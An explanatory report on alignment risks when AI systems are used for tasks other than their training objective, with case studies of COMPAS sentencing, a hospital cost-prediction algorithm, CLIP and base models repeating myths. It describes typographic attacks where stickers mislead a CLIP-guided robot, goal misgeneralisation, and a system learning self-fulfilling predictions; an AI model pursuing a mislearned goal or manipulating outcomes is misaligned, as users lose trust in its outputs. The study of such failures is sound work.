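# Alignment risks when AI systems are used for tasks they were not trained for

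## Training objective, deployed use and safety property

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system by adjusting it to minimise some measured quantity, such as its error in predicting the next word of a text. People often then use the system for something else. The best-known examples are large language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that learn mostly by predicting text. Their users ask them for advice and working code, or have them carry out tasks on a computer. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and one of its questions is which assurances about a system's behaviour still hold when people use it for a task it was not trained for.

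The *training objective* is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. The *deployed use* is the task for which people rely on the system's outputs. *Repurposing* means using a trained system mainly for a task other than the one its training objective measured, with or without further training.

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of its training, so an outsider can follow one model from use to use. The earliest version continues text. Given the first half of a chemistry abstract, it writes a plausible second half. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a quiz sheet. A later version, Olmo 3 Instruct, answers questions in dialogue. The same Instruct model can also act through tools: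 it writes a function's name and input values, outside software runs the function, and the result comes back as text for the next step. People do different things with the output in each of these uses, but the mechanism is the same. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software picks one.

### How developers make a language model

Training starts with text prediction, which takes most of the effort. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then another 100 billion richer in mathematics, code and worked instructions, then a further 50 or 100 billion from long documents. At each position, the training program computes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. This produces a base model. According to *From Tokens To Agents*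 (2026), a guide for researchers, base models treat instructions as "text to complete rather than commands to execute".

All training after base training is called post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with answers worth imitating and continue training the model on them, keeping the same log loss and changing only the text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for today's assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

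The next stage is learning from preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt, then trained a second model (the reward model) to predict those rankings. They then trained the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted ranking, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever scored well. This changes the training objective from the probability of text to the predicted approval of a particular group of people. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs need not come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.

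Finally, the model practises on tasks that a grader can score. The grader may be a program, a model or a person. For Olmo 3's mathematics problems, it is a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. For open-ended chat, another language model gives a mark between 0 and 1. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) writes that in this sequence supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and training against a checking program teaches judgment.

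Models learn to use tools in the same training stages. A tool call is a structured output that makes software carry out an action, and Olmo 3 Instruct learned to write tool calls from about 229,000 recorded episodes. In 200,000 of these, other language models wrote the tools' replies, so no tool ran. An agent is a model that acts over several steps through tools. To build one, developers add the tools, a memory, and the code that connects them to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these additions scaffolding.

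A current assistant starts as a text predictor and is then trained on a series of objectives, each closer to its eventual use than the last. The boundaries between these stages have blurred. For example, Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instruction data into the later part of base training. How much of the gap between training and use this closes is an empirical question.

### Why a low loss does not settle the value in use

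Write c for a stretch of training text, x for the token that follows it, and θ for the model's weights. The objective of base training is an expected loss over training data:

L(θ) = E[ −log p(x | c; θ) ]

For the deployed use, let q be a request drawn from those that people really make, y the model's output, and w whatever happens in the world because of that output. Let u be the worth of the whole episode to the people who rely on the system. The value in use is another expectation:

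V(θ) = E[ u(q, y, w) ]

Training lowers the loss L, but users care about V, which depends on the use u, while L does not. Changing only the use can therefore change V while the weights and L stay the same. For example, a faithful continuation of an abusive forum thread serves a linguist who studies forums but is a failure for a help desk. Reaching the lowest possible L would not fix this, because even the best possible predictor reproduces the proportions in which writers continued such texts, including their errors. L is also undefined for a live request, because nobody has yet written the true next token.

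Training loss also weights each context by how often it appears in the training text, so large errors in rare contexts barely change the average. Suppose one kind of context makes up a millionth of the text and is always followed by the same word. If one model gives that word a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, their average losses differ by about 0.0000046, which no developer would notice. If the deployed use consists of that context, the first model is right 99% of the time and the second 1%.

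Experiments support this, at least for ability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares one-billion-parameter models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. The standard setting gave a loss of 2.6088. Two stronger settings gave worse losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but those models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a similar reversal between a wide 64-layer model and a narrow 256-layer one trained on the same 250 billion tokens. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA looked for a measure on the base model that would predict its quality as a coding agent. None, including the loss on recorded agent sessions, tracked the results closely enough to guide their choices, so they fine-tuned every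 candidate in the same way and tested the results.

These reversals are limited evidence. Lower loss usually goes with better performance, as both papers on the reversals acknowledge, and the differences in loss are mostly small. None of the three measured safety. But if loss cannot reliably rank models by their ability at the next task, it seems unlikely to be a reliable guide to how safely they behave there. In a more striking result, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A modest amount of training on the right objective mattered more to the contractors' preferences than a hundredfold increase in size and the better prediction that comes with it.

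A higher grader score also doesn't guarantee better performance outside training. When Olmo 3's developers trained a model only to follow precise formatting instructions, its score on that skill rose but its score on general chat fell. Their training runs on a single subject earned higher rewards than runs on a mixture of subjects, but the resulting models did not do reliably better on later tests.

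Researchers were studying the mismatch by 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. They noted that training rewards predicting the next word of every document, whether or not the document is true, while users may want only true or helpful text. They also gave an upper bound on the loss on a new task after adaptation. The bound is the smallest loss that adaptation could reach from the base model, plus an error from having seen only a sample of the task. Ordinary learning theory deals with the sampling error, but it does not explain why a low pretraining loss should make the first term small, and they called that link the main challenge. Their formula does not cover adaptation by prompt, where a user describes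 the task and no further training takes place.

Bommasani and colleagues gave a second reason for concern, which they called homogenisation. Nearly all leading language systems of the day were derived from a handful of models, so improvements and defects in one of those models spread to the systems built on it. If many products share a base model, a gap between its objective and their uses may show up in all of them at once. They also wrote that adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model. This is not always true, since post-training removes some defects, but it is the right assumption until someone has checked the adapted model.

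### What a safety property is

From here on, a safety property is a claim about behaviour for stated inputs and a stated use. For every request q in a set Q, the output in use U must be acceptable for that use with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. "The model refuses harmful requests" would need a stated use and failure rate to qualify, as in "In English chat, the model refuses at least 99% of requests of these kinds".

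*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and speed limits, whereas work on frontier AI typically looks at hazards apart from any specific application. A safety case, the structured argument a developer uses to justify a release, can state the context of use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". If the system is then used for customer email, that claim no longer covers it. The system may still be acceptably safe, but someone has to make the argument again for the new use.

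Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked about a model alone. Their example is a phishing email. The text of the email is ordinary, and the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any phishing email would therefore have to refuse to write emails. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because where to install a safeguard is a separate question from what makes a safety claim true. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material such as AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful however it is used. Not producing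 such material is a safety property whose U covers every use. Such properties are a special case, and a developer who claims one has a great deal to prove.

Olmo 3's safety scores are an example of what a typical measurement covers. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 on its developers' safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference tuning and 89.5 at the end of training. The score changed between training stages even while the use stayed the same. The tests measure replies to chat prompts, so they don't show how safe the same model would be with a search tool attached.

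### Three ways to lose one

A safety property can fail after a system is repurposed because training optimised a different quantity from the one now needed, because the inputs differ, or because the outputs have effects they did not have before. These causes correspond respectively to u, q and w in the formula for V. This division is the report's own, not an established taxonomy, and real failures often combine these causes.

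Ouyang and colleagues called the next-token objective "misaligned" with following instructions helpfully and safely. This mismatch between what a model is trained to do and what its users need persists in subtler forms after post-training. Ouyang and colleagues say their own procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A lawyer who relies on the resulting assistant needs correct citations, and a contractor's approval is only a proxy for correctness.

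Changes in inputs are easiest to see with agents. Singhal and colleagues observe that pretraining text contains almost no agent interactions, and that developers usually train base models on passages of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a software repository or its history can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A refusal rate measured on short chat messages therefore applies to a different Q from the one an agent encounters halfway through a long task.

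The third failure can occur even when the text is the same. A command to delete a directory is harmless in a novel or a tutorial, but it deletes the directory if a program executes whatever the model writes. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives a physical example of a robot that does less harm by spilling water in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. An agent's next input also includes the result of its last action, so its actions affect its later inputs.

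Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Alignment of Language Agents* that systems that can only produce text are arguably safer than systems that act in the physical world, though they conceded that the line is fuzzy because the text could be connected to machinery. Developers now routinely connect text output to browsers and code runners, so this reason for thinking such systems safer mostly no longer applies. The paper also noted that text alone can affect the world. If training scores a question-answering system on whether its predictions come true, the system may learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

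Kenton and colleagues classified the causes of bad behaviour by where the designer's specification goes wrong: in the data, in the training process, or in what the designer wants under conditions unlike those of training. They count all of these as mistakes by the designer. Repurposing can cause bad behaviour without such a mistake, because a model that predicts text flawlessly may still behave badly when someone uses it for a different task.

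When asked "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?", GPT-3 replied with similar nonsense. Kenton and colleagues classified this as a failure on unfamiliar inputs, but adding examples of sensible responses to silly questions to the prompt fixed this case and several others without retraining. GPT-3 could therefore answer those questions sensibly, but the original prompt had not made clear that a sensible reply was wanted. GPT-3 still answered many other nonsense questions with nonsense, so unfamiliarity probably explains some of the failures too.

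### Misuse, distribution shift and goal misgeneralisation

Repurposing differs from misuse, which Bommasani and colleagues define as people deliberately using a model's ordinary capabilities to cause harm. When a system is repurposed, there may be no one who intends harm. Very often the developer repurposes it openly, and users want exactly what the developer advertises. The distinction affects the remedy, because suspending malicious accounts does not help an honest user whose assistant is unreliable at its task.

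Distribution shift ordinarily means that inputs differ systematically between training and use while the task stays the same. For example, a speech transcription program trained on studio recordings might be used on a noisy street. The original measure of error is still the right one, and training on more street recordings will probably help. When a system is repurposed for a new task, that measure may be wrong, and more data of the same kind can then make the system better at something other than the new task.

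Goal misgeneralisation is the most closely related problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as the case where an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always in the same place. When the experimenters move the coin, the agent may still avoid every obstacle but go to the wrong spot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Repurposing differs because people change what they want the system to do. In goal misgeneralisation, the designers want the same thing in training and in the test, such as reaching the coin, and the training signal was correct for the situations it covered.

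Post-training gives a text predictor a new intended goal, such as helping the user within certain limits, but the model may instead learn something that only coincided with that goal on the training prompts. Making the model more competent does not correct this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings and a learned estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, a more accurate model of the surroundings lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

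## Earlier cases: risk scores in courts and hospitals, and reused image models

Organisations were reusing predictive systems for new tasks long before chat assistants existed. These older systems are easier to analyse than language models because their outputs are simple, such as a score from 1 to 10, a predicted medical bill or the name of an object. Outsiders could sometimes compare these outputs directly with what the new task required.

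### COMPAS in the sentencing court

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a scoring tool from the company Northpointe that uses a person's criminal file and an interview. Part of its report covers needs, such as housing, work and drug treatment. The rest gives three risk scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial misconduct, any new offence and a new violent offence. Each score is a rank within a comparison population, not the probability that the person will reoffend. A score of 10 means the person is in the riskiest tenth of that population.

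Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court said that Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help the department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. The court wrote that only probation and parole departments used such tools at first, and that the tools were later used in sentencing.

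Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two of the less severe charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report that the trial judge received before sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. It also included a warning against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in determining the appropriate sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment.

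Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that courts should not use COMPAS for decisions about imprisonment because it was not designed for them. He said a judge who did so ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous an individual is. Judges did not know whether the tool compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Thompson likened COMPAS to a car insurer's tables, which sort drivers into groups. The Department of Corrections itself had pointed out that sorting people this way gives a medium or high violence score to a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, even if the offender has never committed a violent offence. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about a tenth of cases and encouraged them to override it.

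The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and let judges go on considering the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court called the tool "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence. COMPAS addresses treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also serves purposes such as deterrence and retribution, and future risk has no bearing on how much punishment a past act deserves.

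The court also required a written notice to judges in every pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores. The notice must state that Northpointe keeps its weighting of factors secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies question whether they rate minority offenders too high. It must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and that it was intended for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

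In practice, the permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart. Judges may use the score to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and a judge who decides that they can't will usually send that person to prison. The difference is how much weight the judge gave the score, which outsiders cannot observe. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. One concurring justice tried to clarify the rule by allowing courts to consider the score but not to rely on it. Another wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, and objected that her colleagues had refused a brief from Northpointe. The main remedy was a longer warning, although the prosecutor had cited the score in argument despite a shorter one.

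Much of the dispute over COMPAS has been about its accuracy, and the court found the evidence mixed. A New York study found its recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, and a 2010 follow-up found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Even if the scores predicted reoffending perfectly, these studies would not settle how a court should use them.

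Northpointe's purpose in designing COMPAS is also less clear than the ruling suggests. Sixteen months earlier, *Connecting the Dots*, a paper by two of the company's staff (Brennan and Ilarraza 2015), had recommended risk and needs assessment to judges. Its list of decisions that the assessment should inform begins with "length of sentence". It advised more incarceration for high-risk offenders, within the bounds of proportionality, and shorter sentences or community alternatives for low-risk ones. It also said that the procedures in COMPAS were "explicitly designed" to meet state laws requiring validated assessments at sentencing. The paper opens with a long attack on mass incarceration, so Brennan and Ilarraza were not aiming for harshness. But Northpointe was promoting the tool for a use that the court later said it was not designed for.

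A statement of purpose is therefore weak evidence of what a tool is fit for, since a maker can have several purposes and change them. It is more useful to ask what the tool has been tested for. The validation studies that Brennan and Ilarraza mention are about predicting reoffending. Brennan and Ilarraza also cite research suggesting that longer sentences may themselves increase crime. If that is right, a high score does not show that more prison would make the person less dangerous. The score forecasts what people with similar records tend to do, but a judge choosing between sentences needs to know what difference each sentence would make.

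Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named this kind of mistake the portability trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. People fall into it when they fail to see that an algorithm designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers have good reasons to value code that runs anywhere, but whether a decision is fair depends on local details that portable code leaves out. With COMPAS, the person, the answers and the score can all be identical in the parole office and the courtroom, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would find nothing wrong. Some later laws, including the European Union's AI Act, impose duties when a system's purpose changes.

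### A hospital algorithm that predicted spending

Nobody could measure how far the score in the Wisconsin case departed from a just sentence, but researchers could measure the equivalent gap in a hospital. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and later medical records for a commercial algorithm. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people a year.

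The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending is its label, the machine learning term for what a model learns to predict. It is also a proxy target, which a system predicts in place of what its users care about, in this case the need for care. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th to consider it.

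Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm would have passed an audit that checked its scores against spending, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then found that, at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score. Spending explained the discrepancy, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper discusses several possible reasons for the lower spending, such as difficulty getting to appointments,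 lower trust in doctors and discrimination, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

An invented example shows how perfect prediction can produce this result. Suppose patients with easy access to care cost $3,000 a year for each chronic condition, and patients with poor access cost $2,000. Anna has easy access, Ben has poor access, and each has four conditions. A perfectly accurate algorithm predicts spending of $12,000 for Anna and $8,000 for Ben. If the programme admits everyone at $12,000 or above, Anna gets a nurse and Ben does not, although they are equally ill. Ben would need six conditions to qualify.

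Let h be a patient's number of conditions and a the spending per condition, so that cost is C = a × h. If the model predicts cost perfectly, patients with a predicted cost of R have R / a conditions on average, so the group with less spending per condition is sicker at the same predicted cost. A better model or more data of the same kind cannot close this gap, because the prediction already has no error. Predicting h instead of C would give Anna and Ben the same score.

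Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the gap with a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients just above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve, because the swaps used patients' actual health in the year being predicted.

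In a second experiment, which comes closer to a practical repair, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk under each model.

| Label | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
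| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions predicts spending somewhat less accurately but nearly doubles the Black share of the group. Doctors, who made the final decision on most enrolments, had raised the Black share much less. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

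The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and changed nothing else in the system. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Changing the label requires a record of something closer to the real target. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) show in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that labels can be compared using little data. Their method estimates how much data a model would need to learn each group's records under a given label. With 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available from the hospital study, they found a clear difference between high-risk Black and White patients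 when the label was spending, and no detectable difference when it was chronic conditions. This helps a hospital choose among the outcomes it already records.

When a model is trained on a proxy because the true outcome is missing, adding an input can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for this. If the prediction is linear in the new input, adding it increases the expected squared error on the true outcome whenever, with the existing inputs held fixed, the new input is on average correlated with the proxy but either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

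Their leading example concerns arrests, which criminal risk tools generally have to use as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, provided that the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime. But that person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the address to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime, and a developer who can see only arrests will think the model has improved. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in a synthetic version of the hospital data. A model trained to predict spending from 128 inputs identified more high-need patients than one that also used past costs and demographic details, for a total of 150 inputs.

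### A new use or a badly chosen target?

The hospital case does not look like repurposing in the everyday sense, because the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. Its developers chose spending as the measure of those needs because the programmes aim partly to save money, sicker patients usually cost more, and insurance claims record costs well. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms on how well they predicted cost. On this view, the fault was a bad label. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) treats mismeasured proxies as a separate source of algorithmic bias that is harder to detect than others.

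Repurposing in the sense used here, however, does not require an earlier use. Health systems relied on the algorithm from the start for something other than what its training objective measured. The same score would have suited an insurer drawing up next year's budget, so whether it was biased depended on how it was used.

Both descriptions fit, and the choice between them mainly affects who has to act. If the developer picked the wrong label, it can replace that label for every customer at once, as this manufacturer began to do. If a customer has started using a tool for a new decision, the developer may not know, and the customer may lack the data to check the tool. COMPAS has both problems, because courts extended it to a new decision and its risk scores were an imperfect measure of what they stood for even in the original one.

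### CLIP and the written word

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that went with them. It has two parts, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a piece of text. Training takes a batch of pictures and captions and adjusts both parts so that matching vectors point in similar directions. If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ is a scaling number, the loss for picture i is

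−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption. This is the log loss of text prediction with the captions in the batch taking the place of the vocabulary.

People usually use CLIP as a classifier rather than to match captions. They write sentences such as "a photo of a cup" and "a photo of a bottle", and take whichever one best matches the picture. This requires no further training, so one model can recognise thousands of kinds of object. Developers have also built CLIP into other systems to process images. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in health care, satellite imaging and content moderation. OpenAI's own model card, *clip vit large patch14*, was meant for researchers and described any deployed use, commercial or not, as "currently out of scope".

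Writing in the image causes the failure that matters most when CLIP is used as a classifier. If someone sticks a handwritten label on an object, CLIP tends to classify the object as whatever is written on the label. This behaviour suits the training objective. A photograph of a shop with "bakery" over the door probably has a caption that mentions a bakery, so a model that reads the sign will match more captions than one that uses only the bread. The training loss does not distinguish recognising an object from reading its name, but a person using CLIP as a classifier needs that distinction.

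Hufe and colleagues traced the behaviour to particular parts of the model. They pasted wrong class names onto photographs and trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the word from CLIP's internal summary of the picture. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. By the last layer, the classifiers recovered the word more than 99% of the time. A small set of attention heads, which are components that move information from one part of the input to another, carried the word into the summary. Switching off at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22% and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary pictures in the main test.

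The same heads would help someone searching a photo archive for street signs, so the repair does not suit every use. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their altered models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied this error in a simulated home, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it to a given place. They put a printed sticker bearing the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, so that the robot would come across it before the real object. They kept 59 of the 1,199 test episodes. Without the sticker, the robot had completed the whole task in 10 of these and failed only at the final placement in the other 49. With the sticker, it picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 episodes, or 67.8%.

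In 37 of those 40 cases, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot picked up the knife instead. The robot also keeps a map of where things are, and CLIP's mistaken label went into the map. In several episodes, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for some seconds, and then came back to collect it based only on the stored label.

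Raising the threshold enough to exclude the stickers would also have excluded the real targets. The robot accepted an object as its target when CLIP's similarity score exceeded 0.28. Ordinary wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, while real targets and stickers both scored between 0.28 and 0.30.

The experiment shows how a labelling error becomes a physical action when no person looks at the label in between, but these figures do not give a failure rate for household robots. The original robot recognises objects with a different program that writing does not mislead, and Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to study the effect. They justify this choice by pointing out that other robots do use CLIP, and they first confirmed that stickers fool one of these, a navigation system built by others. Even without interference, their robot finished only 10 of 1,199 tasks.

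The stickers were a deliberate attack, but an ordinary object with a misleading label, such as a coffee jar full of screws, can cause the same error. Other models share CLIP's weakness. Iranmanesh and Liu cite a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Some newer robot models use a successor to CLIP called SigLIP, which is also vulnerable despite having a different loss function. The known defences reduce the errors but do not eliminate them.

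### Do old habits survive new training?

CLIP's users mostly used the model without further training, whereas the older practice in computer vision was to fine-tune a model for each new job. A developer would start with a model that had learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and train it further on a smaller set of pictures, such as X-rays or aircraft. The way developers now adapt language models developed directly from this method, called transfer learning. It raises the question of whether the new training removes tendencies the model learned in its original training.

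In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues tested whether a model's biases persist when it is adapted to new images. To create a bias of known origin, they added an artificial mark to ImageNet pictures of one kind of object, so that a model could learn to treat the mark as evidence of that object. They then adapted the model to other image collections and compared it with one first trained on unmarked pictures. The model trained on marked pictures remained more sensitive to the mark after its new training. Biases learned from the unaltered ImageNet collection could also carry over.

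More worryingly, this could happen even when the researchers had removed the bias from the new data. A developer can therefore inspect every picture used for fine-tuning, find nothing wrong and still release a model with a fault from its earlier training. The likely reason is that fine-tuning corrects behaviour that produces errors on the new pictures. If the mark never appears in them, relying on it produces no errors, so training does little to undo it. These results give some experimental support, in image models, to Bommasani and colleagues' warning about inherited defects.

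### What changes with language models

All three systems did reasonably well at something their makers could measure, but none of those measurements covered the later use. The cases differ in how easily someone could discover this. Anyone can see that a robot is holding a knife when it should be holding a cup. It is harder to see that a score misjudges how ill patients are, but a hospital can compare the score with its records of diagnoses and blood tests. No record shows whether a criminal sentence is just, so the Wisconsin court had to argue from the purposes of punishment. People use language models for tasks across this whole range, from writing code that tests can check to giving advice that no later measurement can prove right or wrong.

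Replacing the label worked in the hospital because the system produced one number for one decision. A language model produces text for an open-ended set of decisions, and no single label could replace next-word prediction for all of them. Developers instead keep the predictor and train it further, so the transfer learning experiments are a closer parallel than the hospital case. Unlike defendants with a COMPAS score, users of a language model can also describe the task in the prompt, which is sometimes enough.

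Judges and doctors made the final decisions in the two risk-score cases. This was only a modest safeguard, since the doctors corrected so little, but the simulated robot had no such check. The robot was also the only one of the three systems that stored its earlier errors, in its map, and then used them as inputs to later actions. The same happens with language models that act as agents.

The closest parallel to the hospital algorithm is a simpler case, in which a base model answers a factual question without tools. The model predicts what people would write next. What people write usually matches what is true, much as higher spending usually goes with worse illness, but in both cases the mismatches are not random.

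## Text predictors used to answer questions

If most people who write about a subject are mistaken, a base model's most probable answer to a question about it is mistaken too.

Take the question of what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, but a popular myth holds that they get arthritis. Suppose 70% of the training texts that raise the question repeat the myth and 30% give the correct answer. If the model gives the myth a probability p and the correct answer the rest, its average log loss on these texts is

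−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The expected loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 (using natural logarithms) when the model repeats the myth with probability p = 0.7. A model that gave the correct answer 99% of the time would have a loss of 3.23, so further training would move p toward 0.7 and make the model give the correct answer less often. A half-trained model that treated both answers as equally likely would have a loss of 0.69, and finishing its training would make it repeat the myth more often.

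How often users see the myth also depends on how the software picks tokens. They see it 70% of the time if the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most probable answer. Documents that begin like a rheumatology textbook are mostly correct about knuckle cracking, so a prompt in that style lowers the probability of the myth. A model can therefore give the wrong answer even when it has learned the correct one.

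### What the probabilities represent

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three things people want from a model's probabilities: how often writers say something, how often it happens, and which single answer is best. Their main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time, although writers mention heads in 80% of sentences about tosses.

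| What the probabilities should represent | Coin toss | Knuckle question |
|---|---|---|
| The text source | Heads 80%, tails 20% | Myth 70%, correct answer 30% |
| The world | Heads 60%, tails 40% | Correct answer 100% |
| The best single answer | Heads every time | Correct answer every time |

A novelist who wants realistic dialogue needs predictions of what the text's source would write, while a bookmaker setting odds needs the probabilities of real events. Someone calling tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should call heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. Calling heads at random on 60% of tosses, to match the coin, would be right only 52% of the time.

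Base training only teaches a model to predict text from its source. That text would match the world if writers reported everything faithfully and equally often, but they leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. The most common claim in the text is not reliably the best answer either. The majority is probably right when writers make mistakes independently, but people who repeat a myth have usually heard it from one another.

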